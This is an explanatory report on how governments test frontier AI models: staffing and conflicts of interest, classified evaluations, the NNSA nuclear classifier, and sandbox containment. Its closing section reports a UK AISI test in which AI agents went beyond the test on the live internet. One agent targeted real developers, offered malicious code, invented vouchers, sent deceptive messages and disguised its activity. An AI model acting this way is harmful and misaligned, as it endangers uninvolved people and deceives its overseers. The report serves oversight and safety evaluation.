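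British law normally requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees this rule, can allow exemptions, and UK AISI has used one in its recruitment. An exemption lets a department hire faster, which matters when a researcher already has a job offer from a developer. Staff hired under an exemption must still follow the rules on conflicts of interest.

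### American routes for temporary staff

The best-known American law for exchanging staff is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A federal agency can use it to borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits, or to lend them its own. A posting lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it for two more. They negotiate whether the agency pays all, part or none of the salary.

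CAISI could use the Act to borrow a professor of computer security but not an engineer from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, because the Act does not cover commercial companies. The government's main scheme for borrowing experts therefore excludes the people who know most about frontier models.

NIST also hosts guest researchers, who work in its laboratories under a written agreement, usually while another organisation pays them. A developer's employee could in principle work at NIST this way, or under a cooperative research and development agreement like the one CAISI signed with OpenMined. The Defense Department has a separate legal power to exchange employees with private companies, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

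Technology fellowships bring people into government for a fixed term, typically a year or two. In the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, the government pays the fellows, who work for an agency as temporary employees. Some non-profits pay the fellows they place in government, so an agency also has to check who funds the non-profit. A fellow who has resigned from a developer has fewer ties to it than a secondee, but may hope to return.

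### British secondments

British rules make it easier for the government to borrow staff from a company. Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* describes inward secondments, in which someone from outside works for a department but remains employed by their own organisation, and outward secondments, in which a civil servant works elsewhere but remains a civil servant.

The home organisation normally keeps the secondee on its payroll, and the host reimburses the salary, pension contributions and other costs. The two organisations set the terms in a secondment agreement. A posting may last from several months to two years, or longer for a specific business reason. Someone seconded into a government department goes through the same checks as any new civil servant, plus any security vetting the post requires. The department also checks for conflicts of interest arising from the secondee's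 employer or outside interests.

The government already uses secondments to get technical staff. A brochure from Government Digital and Data (2026) offers digital secondments of 6 to 12 months in roles such as technical architect and lead developer, and asks people to declare outside interests when they apply. Some of the posts are at deputy director level, so secondees can hold real authority rather than only advise.

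These general rules do not prevent a developer from lending an engineer to UK AISI, or the institute from lending a tester to a developer, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have a formal staff exchange with any frontier developer. Individual secondments may have happened unannounced. A standing scheme would be harder to miss, because it would need published terms to attract applicants and reassure rival companies.

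A two-way staff exchange would carry different risks in each direction. A developer's engineer working at UK AISI could learn which tests the institute is preparing and how other companies' safeguards fail. An institute tester working at a developer would learn about that company in depth, then return to the institute and evaluate the company alongside staff there who had become friends. The second risk is easier to manage because the institute can assign the returning tester to other companies' models for a while.

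### Industry 100

Britain runs a scheme of this kind in cyber security. Industry 100, which started in October 2016 according to The Paypers, places private-sector specialists in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC says secondees work from one day a week to one day a month. All need a Security Check clearance, a level of British vetting for people who see sensitive material.

Employers continue to pay the staff they second to the NCSC, which the NCSC says is meant "to maintain independence". Under the usual Civil Service arrangement, the host reimburses the salary. The NCSC's approach gives secondees no financial reason to please the NCSC and prevents companies from treating the scheme as a source of income, but it does not protect against secondees who want to please their employers.

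In October 2025 the NCSC reported a record 160 secondees, 43 of whom had joined that year. The other 117 had stayed from earlier years, so most companies and secondees evidently thought the secondments worth continuing. The 160 would equal 32 full-time staff if they all worked one day a week, or about eight if they all worked one day a month. The real figure is somewhere in between, which would still be a large addition to a small evaluation team.

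The secondees' work that year included researching cyber risks to aviation, such as risks to satellite navigation, and helping with an NCSC system for sharing threat information. The scheme also recruited more expertise in artificial intelligence. NCSC hosts rated over 80% of secondees "valuable", "highly valuable" or "indispensable". This is encouraging, but the hosts had chosen the secondees and did not have to pay for them. The ratings also don't measure whether any secondee favoured their employer or took confidential information back to it.

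A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies in the scheme, which may compete with each other, send staff to the same place to work together and with officials on neutral ground (openparliament.ca). The witness presented this as a way to relieve short-term shortages of specialists.

Using the NCSC's secondment model for AI evaluation would require at least one change, to deal with conflicts of interest. A bank and an energy company both gain when the NCSC gets better at stopping hackers, and the NCSC isn't evaluating either of them. A developer's secondee at UK AISI, however, would be working for the body that tests the developer's products and those of its rivals. If the secondee joined the team attacking a competitor's unreleased model, the competitor would probably stop supplying the model.

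A part-time scheme could still work for tasks that do not involve company secrets. Secondees could help build cyber ranges, check whether a biology question has a clear answer, or improve the scaffolding in UK AISI's open-source software. They could also teach evaluators how to run long tasks efficiently. The institute would have to keep the final test questions from them. A day a week is enough for this kind of work but too little for an urgent test before a launch.

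### Joint working teams

Joint teams avoid most of these problems because nobody changes employer. In the 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, each side paid and managed its own people, and the companies decided what documents and tools to share.

The evaluators still learned a lot about how the safeguards worked, and the engineers learned how skilled attackers approach them. This seems to have been enough for finding and fixing flaws in one product. Meeting every week for three months also creates weaker ties than a secondment, because the evaluators do not depend on the engineers' employer for a salary or a career.

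But a joint team sees only what the developer shares. UK AISI's testers could ask for a special configuration when they knew what they needed, but they did not work on site, where they might have overheard that a training run had behaved strangely. A developer that wanted to keep an awkward result out of the project could also just not mention it. Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap by working inside the developer.

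### The usual safeguards

Governments have long hired people from the industries they oversee, and they manage the resulting conflicts of interest mainly through recusal, divestment, cooling-off periods and secrecy rules.

A US criminal statute forbids federal employees to take part in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Under ethics regulations, officials should also normally recuse themselves, for a year after leaving an employer, from specific matters to which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can make an exception if it needs the official badly enough.

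Recusal works well in a large agency but badly in a small one. If CAISI had ten jailbreaking specialists and six had recently left OpenAI, for example, recusal would bar the six people best able to test OpenAI's next model from working on it.

Evaluators who own equity in one developer also have a conflict of interest when they test its competitors, and recusal from that developer's models does not remove it. A former OpenAI engineer who still owns OpenAI shares might stay away from OpenAI's models but test Anthropic's, and a severe report on Anthropic could raise the value of those shares. Evaluators therefore need to sell or surrender any equity they hold in AI developers.

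Divestment, or selling shares to remove a conflict of interest, is harder with shares in a private company than with shares on a stock exchange. The company may restrict sales, and employees who resign usually lose shares that have not yet vested (become their own). For an early employee of a successful developer, a government job can cost more in lost equity than it pays in salary. Staff on secondment from a developer cannot really divest, because the developer still employs them, so an institute has to rely on recusal and on assigning them suitable work.

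Cooling-off rules limit what officials can do after they leave government. American law permanently bars former officials from representing others before the government on specific matters involving particular parties if they worked on those matters personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a period after leaving. These rules restrict contact with the government, but they generally do not stop a CAISI tester from joining a developer the day after resigning. In Britain, civil servants may need approval for an outside job for up to two years after leaving, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period.

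An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may be lenient with it. That hope could also make the evaluator more thorough, because security researchers build their reputations by finding serious flaws, and developers hire the people who find them. This possibility is less reassuring when the findings stay confidential, because then only the developer knows how good the tester was.

Secrecy rules apply for longer. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and private confidentiality agreements can bind guest researchers and secondees. These rules protect documents, code and weights, which leave traces when copied, much better than they protect know-how. A tester who has watched one company's classifier miss a type of disguised request will naturally try the same disguise at the next company. If the tester now works for that company's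 safety team, the public may benefit. But knowing which training method failed at a rival would save a competitor months of work, and it would be hard to prove where the idea came from.

An institute can reduce this risk by giving each tester only what a particular test needs, and by waiting a few months before assigning anyone who has just seen one company's design to that company's closest rival. Both measures make a small team less flexible.

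### Collin Burns and CAISI

These rules do little to settle political objections, as the Commerce Department's choice of a CAISI director showed in April 2026. The department first chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic and had given up his Anthropic equity. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

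Accounts differ on whether Burns ever properly held the post. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites sources who said that the department chose Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Her article first said that Burns would leave CAISI, and a note records the change. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says Burns left less than a week after taking office. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* describes Burns as a director who resigned, and cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign.

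A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to the Post, as summarised in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The Post's explanation fits the timing, but the government has not confirmed it.

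Burns had already given up his equity, which removed the most direct way he could profit from favouring Anthropic. The remaining concern was loyalty to former colleagues, or the appearance of it, and the normal remedy for that is recusal.

Recusal would have been unusually disruptive for Burns. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers with announced CAISI agreements, and he had worked for both. The one-year rule would have covered Anthropic, his most recent employer, so a deputy would have had to renegotiate its agreement and approve reports on its models. Two months later the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and Financial Express, citing Politico, says Fall held discussions with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. A recused director would have had to leave those discussions to someone else.

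There was a reasonable case for not choosing Burns, because a director must be able to deal with every major developer. But his employment history was no secret, so the matter should have been decided before he was appointed. The case was also weaker for any job below director. Burns could have led research on test methods while others handled Anthropic, and CAISI would have kept someone who had worked inside two frontier developers.

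If governments disqualify people for past employment, whatever they give up, they will have to do without most of the people who have trained a frontier model. The argument for disqualifying them is that formal rules don't address beliefs, and someone who has spent years at a company may share its views about which dangers are serious, even with no shares and no intention of returning. Anthropic has strong public positions on AI risk, and an administration that disagrees with them is entitled to want a director who also disagrees. But that is an argument about policy, and it applies equally to a director from the Energy Department or a university.

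After this episode, researchers considering leaving a developer for CAISI also know that they could give up equity, which may be worth more than a lifetime of government pay, and still lose the job within a week. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that Burns's replacement, Fall, was resigning after three months, and the administration gave no reason.

### Embedded evaluators

The newest idea is to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: embedded third-party evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

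"Third-party" evaluators come from outside the developer, for instance from a research group like Apollo Research. With far more time than the three days Apollo had to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, an embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, compare earlier versions, read records of how it behaved on the company's own work and ask engineers about anything odd. The evaluator could also look for dangerous behaviour during internal use, which tests timed to a public launch can miss entirely.

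Before either pledge can place evaluators inside a company, the company has to choose them or let someone else choose them, agree on what they may see, and settle who pays them. An evaluator who can enter the building but cannot see training logs might learn less than UK AISI did from outside in 2025. If the developer pays, the evaluator has the same conflict of interest as a commercial auditor. A government, a foundation or a common fund that all developers contribute to would be a better source of payment.

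An ordinary secondment would be the wrong legal form for placing an evaluator, even one from government, with a developer. The host normally directs a secondee's daily work, and an evaluator who takes instructions from the company under evaluation is not independent. The evaluator's own organisation should set the questions and receive the answers.

Critics' main objection is that a company that invites an evaluator in can also end the arrangement. It would be most tempted to do so when the evaluator had found something that might delay a valuable product. It could avoid a public break by letting a contract expire, moving sensitive work to a team the evaluator cannot visit, or answering questions slowly. Government evaluators already depend on companies' consent in the same way, as UK AISI found that same September when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1.

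Other industries use law to protect inspectors' independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and an operator cannot remove them because it dislikes a report. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, since people who work together for years tend to see things the same way. AI developers could agree to rotate evaluators now, but only a legislature or a regulator could give evaluators the same right to stay.

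Without a law to prevent it, a contract could discourage a developer from withdrawing. The contract could run for a fixed term that covers several model releases, require months of notice, and allow the evaluators to announce that their access had ended or been reduced, without revealing secrets. The developer could still withdraw, but customers, investors and governments would know.

Developers also have reason to worry that an embedded evaluator, who learns more about unreleased models than almost any outsider, may soon work for a rival. Evaluators who want lasting access should expect to give up shares in all developers and accept a paid waiting period before joining a competitor. In return, the developer should not be able to use confidentiality to stop them from telling the government about a serious danger.

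## Security clearance and classified testing

A developer can share its own secrets with anyone it trusts, under a contract that protects them. But only the government decides who may learn a state secret, and passing one on without permission can be a crime. These rules exclude most of a developer's staff from the tests where governments can contribute the most.

### Why the marking has to be secret

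Suppose a government physicist asks a model to solve a problem in nuclear weapon design, and the model writes a plausible page of engineering. Only someone who already knows the real solution can tell whether the page would help a weapon-maker or waste years of their time. If the physicist then tells the developer that the answer was correct, she confirms a secret. Even saying that the second attempt was better than the first reveals information, because the developer's engineers can compare the two.

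A test question may itself be sensitive, since it shows which problems weapon designers consider important. American officials interpret the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as classifying information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A model trained only on public text could therefore, in principle, write classified information, and the developer's ordinary servers would then hold a copy.

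Cyber security has a similar problem. A very realistic test of hacking ability would use flaws that an intelligence agency has found and the software's maker does not know about. An agency that shared such a flaw with an AI developer would risk revealing it to anyone who had broken into the developer's systems. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that put the leading developers at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND meant level 3 to stop criminal gangs and rogue insiders, not the best state hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, but if it is right, an agency has good reason to hesitate before sending OpenAI or Anthropic a secret test.

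Secrecy therefore prevents the detailed exchange between testers and engineers that produced the fixes of 2025.

### Clearances and need-to-know

A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak would do. Some intelligence is divided into closed categories called compartments, each of which requires a further approval. The Energy Department grants its own clearances, called L and Q, for nuclear weapons information. In Britain, the Security Check allows regular access to Secret material, and people who regularly work unsupervised with Top Secret material need Developed Vetting.

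In both countries, a government body or an approved contractor has to sponsor the applicant. People with a clearance must also have a need to know, meaning their work requires the specific information. An engineer cleared to discuss a cyber test would have no right to see the results of a nuclear one.

Security clearance vetting in the United States takes months. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives averages for the whole government. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) covers contractors' staff, whose position is closer to that of an AI developer's engineers. A more recent ClearanceJobs report gives averages that include the slowest cases.

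| Cases measured | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, fastest 90%, October–December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Contractors, fastest 90%, same quarter | 156 days | 227 days |
| Newer overall averages | 176 days for the two main stages | 243 days |

The government-wide figures are lower partly because they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains. The earlier figures left out the slowest tenth of cases, so the newest ones do not show that vetting has slowed. An engineer who has lived in several countries may well be in that tenth, since investigators have more to check.

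A Top Secret clearance takes seven or eight times as long as the 30 days the government may have with a new model under Executive Order 14409. A developer that wants cleared staff for a test has to start the clearance process well before the model is ready. In Britain, a Security Check usually takes weeks and Developed Vetting several months.

Nationality is a bigger obstacle, because frontier developers recruit worldwide. Normally only American citizens can hold a US clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but only up to Secret and not to nuclear weapons information. The person who understands a model best might therefore never be allowed to see why it failed a test. Britain is more flexible, since foreign nationals can pass a Security Check, but departments usually expect about five years' residence for it and ten for Developed Vetting. They also reserve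 some posts for British citizens.

Google DeepMind faces this problem in both countries because it is based in London, belongs to an American company and has agreements with both governments. A British engineer at the company with a British clearance could receive classified American information only if the US government had agreed to release it to Britain.

### Secure rooms and networks

People with clearances also need an approved place to work. American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in rooms with soundproofed walls, alarms and controlled entry, where phones are banned. The computers are on separate networks, and an official must formally approve each system before it handles classified data. Britain has similar rules. A company that wants to keep classified material on its premises needs a clearance for the site as well as the staff, and American officials check whether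 foreigners own or control the company.

These rules slow routine evaluation work. An evaluator cannot paste a puzzling log into a message to the developer. A new version of the model may need fresh approval before it can run on the classified network, so testers can fall behind the version that customers use. AI specialists with clearance are also scarce, and the secure network needs enough processors to run a frontier model.

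### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for America's nuclear weapons, have published the best example of how to overcome these barriers. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would help someone make a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, presumably because Amazon already ran data centres for classified work.

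The pilot continued until February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous June. Customers were already using both models, so this testing took place after deployment.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA used what it learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it.

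The list let Anthropic look for conversations that only a weapon-maker would be likely to have, instead of judging whether an answer about weapon design was correct. Judging correctness requires secret information, but recognising such a conversation may require only a description of the signs, such as a combination of topics that no student or power engineer would normally need together. The NNSA could supply that description without giving the solutions to the design problems.

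Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels nuclear conversations as they happen. The two sides could not share their own material to test it, because the NNSA's examples were classified and Anthropic had promised its customers to protect their conversations, so they used synthetic data. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

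In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. There were no false positives, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which amounted to 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. A set of 300 would have contained roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones.

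Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. Even if the true rate were 3.7%, a test of that size would produce no false positives about one time in 20. In real use, almost all nuclear conversations are innocent. If 100 in a million were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but a false-positive rate of just 1% would add about 10,000 false alarms.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, it flagged conversations about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers used deliberately worrying prompts, whereas a real weapon-maker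 would try to sound innocent.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), 16 months after the testing began. By then the company had moved on to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but the classifier was still useful because it works on conversations regardless of which model wrote the answers. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

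The classifier addresses misuse but does not show how much Claude knows. Anthropic's account gives the classifier's scores but not the red-teamers' conclusions about the model's own ability, so the public cannot tell how serious the original danger was. It is also unclear whether the work continued in 2026. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Trump told federal agencies on 27 February that year to stop using Anthropic's technology.

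### TRAINS and the 2026 agreements

The NNSA partnership covered one company and one kind of weapon, whereas the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce brings experts from many agencies into a single programme. CAISI founded the taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members as the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Defense brought in the National Security Agency (NSA), Energy ten of its laboratories, and Homeland Security its cyber defence agency, CISA.

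By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They contribute specialists, technical facilities and methods, and carry out joint red-teaming and risk assessments. This work covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

This arrangement suits the need-to-know rule because CAISI's staff can run a model and record its answers, while a weapons laboratory assesses the answers that only its scientists may judge. The developer also deals with only one agency. But according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, the taskforce also aims to distribute findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space". A developer that shares a model with CAISI to improve the model's safeguards may therefore also be informing agencies that want to use its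 abilities.

NIST announced that CAISI's May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, but did not explain in the announcement how this testing would work. The government could copy the model onto its own classified network, which would protect the questions and the scoring but take the weights out of the developer's control. Or the model could stay on the developer's servers, which would leave the developer in control of the weights but limit testers to unclassified questions. The testers would then score the answers in a secure room. A cloud company with classified data centres could also host the model for both sides.

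Commercial models already run on classified networks. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, that is working out how to run AI safely at the highest classification levels. Classified testing is becoming more practical as more of the necessary machines and approvals are in place. However, these agencies are installing models for their own use, whereas evaluators often want an unreleased model with its refusals removed. A developer has much more reason to keep that version on its own servers.

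### The classified cyber benchmark

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 instructs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials.

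It is unclear whether "such a determination" refers to the threshold or to the decision on a particular model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. The Congressional Research Service says the order also does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark, or with what resources.

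Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no criteria for what is appropriate and no deadline, and it does not clearly name who decides. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd assumed that the NSA's director decides, but the order gives the director only the power to determine which models are covered.

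Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) points out that developers may never hear the result. It quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, complaining of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He argues that developers can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label. He is right about models on public sale, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. Before release, the agency would find it hard to measure a closed model without the developer's help, so in practice the developer has more choice than Koopman suggests. The label also imposes no duties under section 3. His complaint would be much stronger if another law or a government contract attached consequences to the label.

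There are good reasons to keep some of the benchmark secret. If it includes vulnerabilities that the NSA has found but not disclosed, publishing it would help attackers. Unpublished vulnerabilities also make a better test, because no model can have learned the answers in training, as Astra apparently did with parts of ExploitBench. Keeping the threshold secret stops a developer from adjusting its model to score just below it. These arguments are strongest for the test questions and weaker for the general method, the list of skills tested and the reasons for a particular result.

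The public knows little about how the programme has worked. On 27 August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or disclose whether any had supplied an unreleased model. "We want access to all the models," he said. Defense One notes that access could mean security testing, ordinary use of a company's service, or a copy of the model inside a government network.

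In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the review of GPT-6 Astra "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish a review's results or even confirm that it took place. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

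### What a bare verdict costs

When a model is covered, its developer needs to know which ability took it over the threshold, even though being covered is not a fault. If the model is unusually good at writing code that exploits browser flaws, the developer can train its filters to recognise such code. If the model can carry out a long attack on a company network, account checks and monitoring over many hours may matter more. A developer told only that its model is covered has to guess which safeguards to tighten or tighten them all, and so blocks more legitimate security work than necessary.

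A developer could try to work out why its model failed by submitting altered versions. Each verdict gives only a yes or no, so separating eight possible causes would take at least three verdicts. If each took the full 30 days, three verdicts would take about three months. The NSA would also have reason to refuse such requests, because a developer could use the same method to map the secret benchmark.

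A "not covered" result with no further detail carries a different risk, because a badly run test may have underestimated the model. The developer's engineers would often spot this in the logs, but not if the logs are classified.

UK AISI's open report on the Zero Energy test lets outsiders see the test's many limitations, including the lack of legacy systems and real users, as Help Net Security notes, and the router fault. An equivalent fault in the NSA's benchmark could affect every result without any outsider knowing.

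The British example has limits as a model for the US government. UK AISI could describe its network without revealing real undisclosed flaws because the network was fictional. An open report also does not rule out secret work alongside it. In April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios.

Budd wrote his letter after reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Companies cannot use such warnings when choosing a model if the findings are classified.

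### Getting useful results to developers

One remedy is to get security clearances for a few of the developer's own staff. They could read the full results, check the logs for mistakes and recommend fixes. Some developers probably have suitable staff already. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it had put models on classified government networks, and four AI companies won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. It is not publicly known whether any cleared employee has received the results of a classified evaluation.

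Cleared engineers cannot explain what they have learned to the colleagues who would do most of the work. They could ask for certain training examples without saying why, but the fix might reveal the secret. For example, if a filter blocks one unusual phrase, anyone who can read its code can tell that the phrase matters. A small group drawn only from American citizens may also lack the right experts.

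Unclassified proxy tests avoid this by measuring similar skills without secret content. CAISI has tried this in chemistry with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes their benchmark, DualChem, as 600 questions on realistic chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. A developer can act on that finding without clearance by training its model to weigh the risk before answering.

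An unclassified proxy test may be a poor guide to the real danger. A model could do well on ordinary chemistry and still fail at the step that stops most weapon-makers, and only someone with classified knowledge could tell. A government could check by running the proxy and a classified test on the same dozen models, then publishing only how closely the two rankings agree. Developers would then know how far to trust the proxy, and the classified questions would stay secret.

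Written summaries that omit secrets are the best-proven way to share classified findings more widely, and intelligence agencies have long produced them. The NNSA's list of indicators served the same purpose for Anthropic and led to a working safeguard. NIST's March 2026 slides show that CAISI's memoranda with developers also provide for confidential sharing of results to improve safeguards. The phrase "as appropriate" would allow the NSA to write summaries for developers too, but would not require it to.

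Summaries are slow to produce because someone with authority has to check each sentence. A cautious official will also remove the details that an engineer most needs. The NNSA had been testing for a year when it shared its list, while the review under the order lasts at most 30 days. The agencies could save time by agreeing in advance on a standard form that lists the type of skill tested, the level the model reached and the kind of safeguard likely to help. In urgent cases, a few cleared staff at each developer could receive the details left out of the summary.

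None of these remedies lets an outsider check the classified benchmark itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources, which could be hard to fit into a 30-day review. The centres could catch a broken test or a badly configured model, though the Pentagon-funded ones would be checking the work of the NSA, which is itself part of the Pentagon.

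## Containing dangerous tests and answering for accidents

Besides protecting secrets, a classified network has no link to the internet, so a model that misbehaves there cannot reach anyone outside. Evaluators also test models on research systems that are connected to the internet, often with the safeguards off so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

Someone may then steal the model, or a login that gives access to it without its filters. The model may also act outside the test. The main protection against this is a sandbox, an isolated environment that carries out the model's commands and limits what they can affect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, warned that models become harder to test safely as they become more capable. The problem is worst in hacking tests, because breaking out of a sandbox takes the same skill.

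UK AISI was studying this problem before it had an accident of its own. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In April it reported that an agent inside a sandbox on its research platform had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research. The accident that July involved no escape, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access.

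### The July incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The institute carried out 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges. It gave the agents access to the open internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

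| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent mistook two real software developers unconnected with the test for legitimate targets. It offered malicious code to a public open-source project, invented people to vouch for the code and sent deceptive messages to the people in charge. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

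About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but this rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on the work of earlier ones, and all the runs used the same exercise.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code and passed it on to everyone who used the project.

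On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone at the institute noticed.

### Why the agents went so far

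Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that UK AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the fact that the classifiers were off. The institute largely accepts the criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved.

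Open internet access made unsanctioned actions possible, and nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. Even so, 112 of the 122 runs had no recorded unsanctioned action. Task difficulty also contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. Other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

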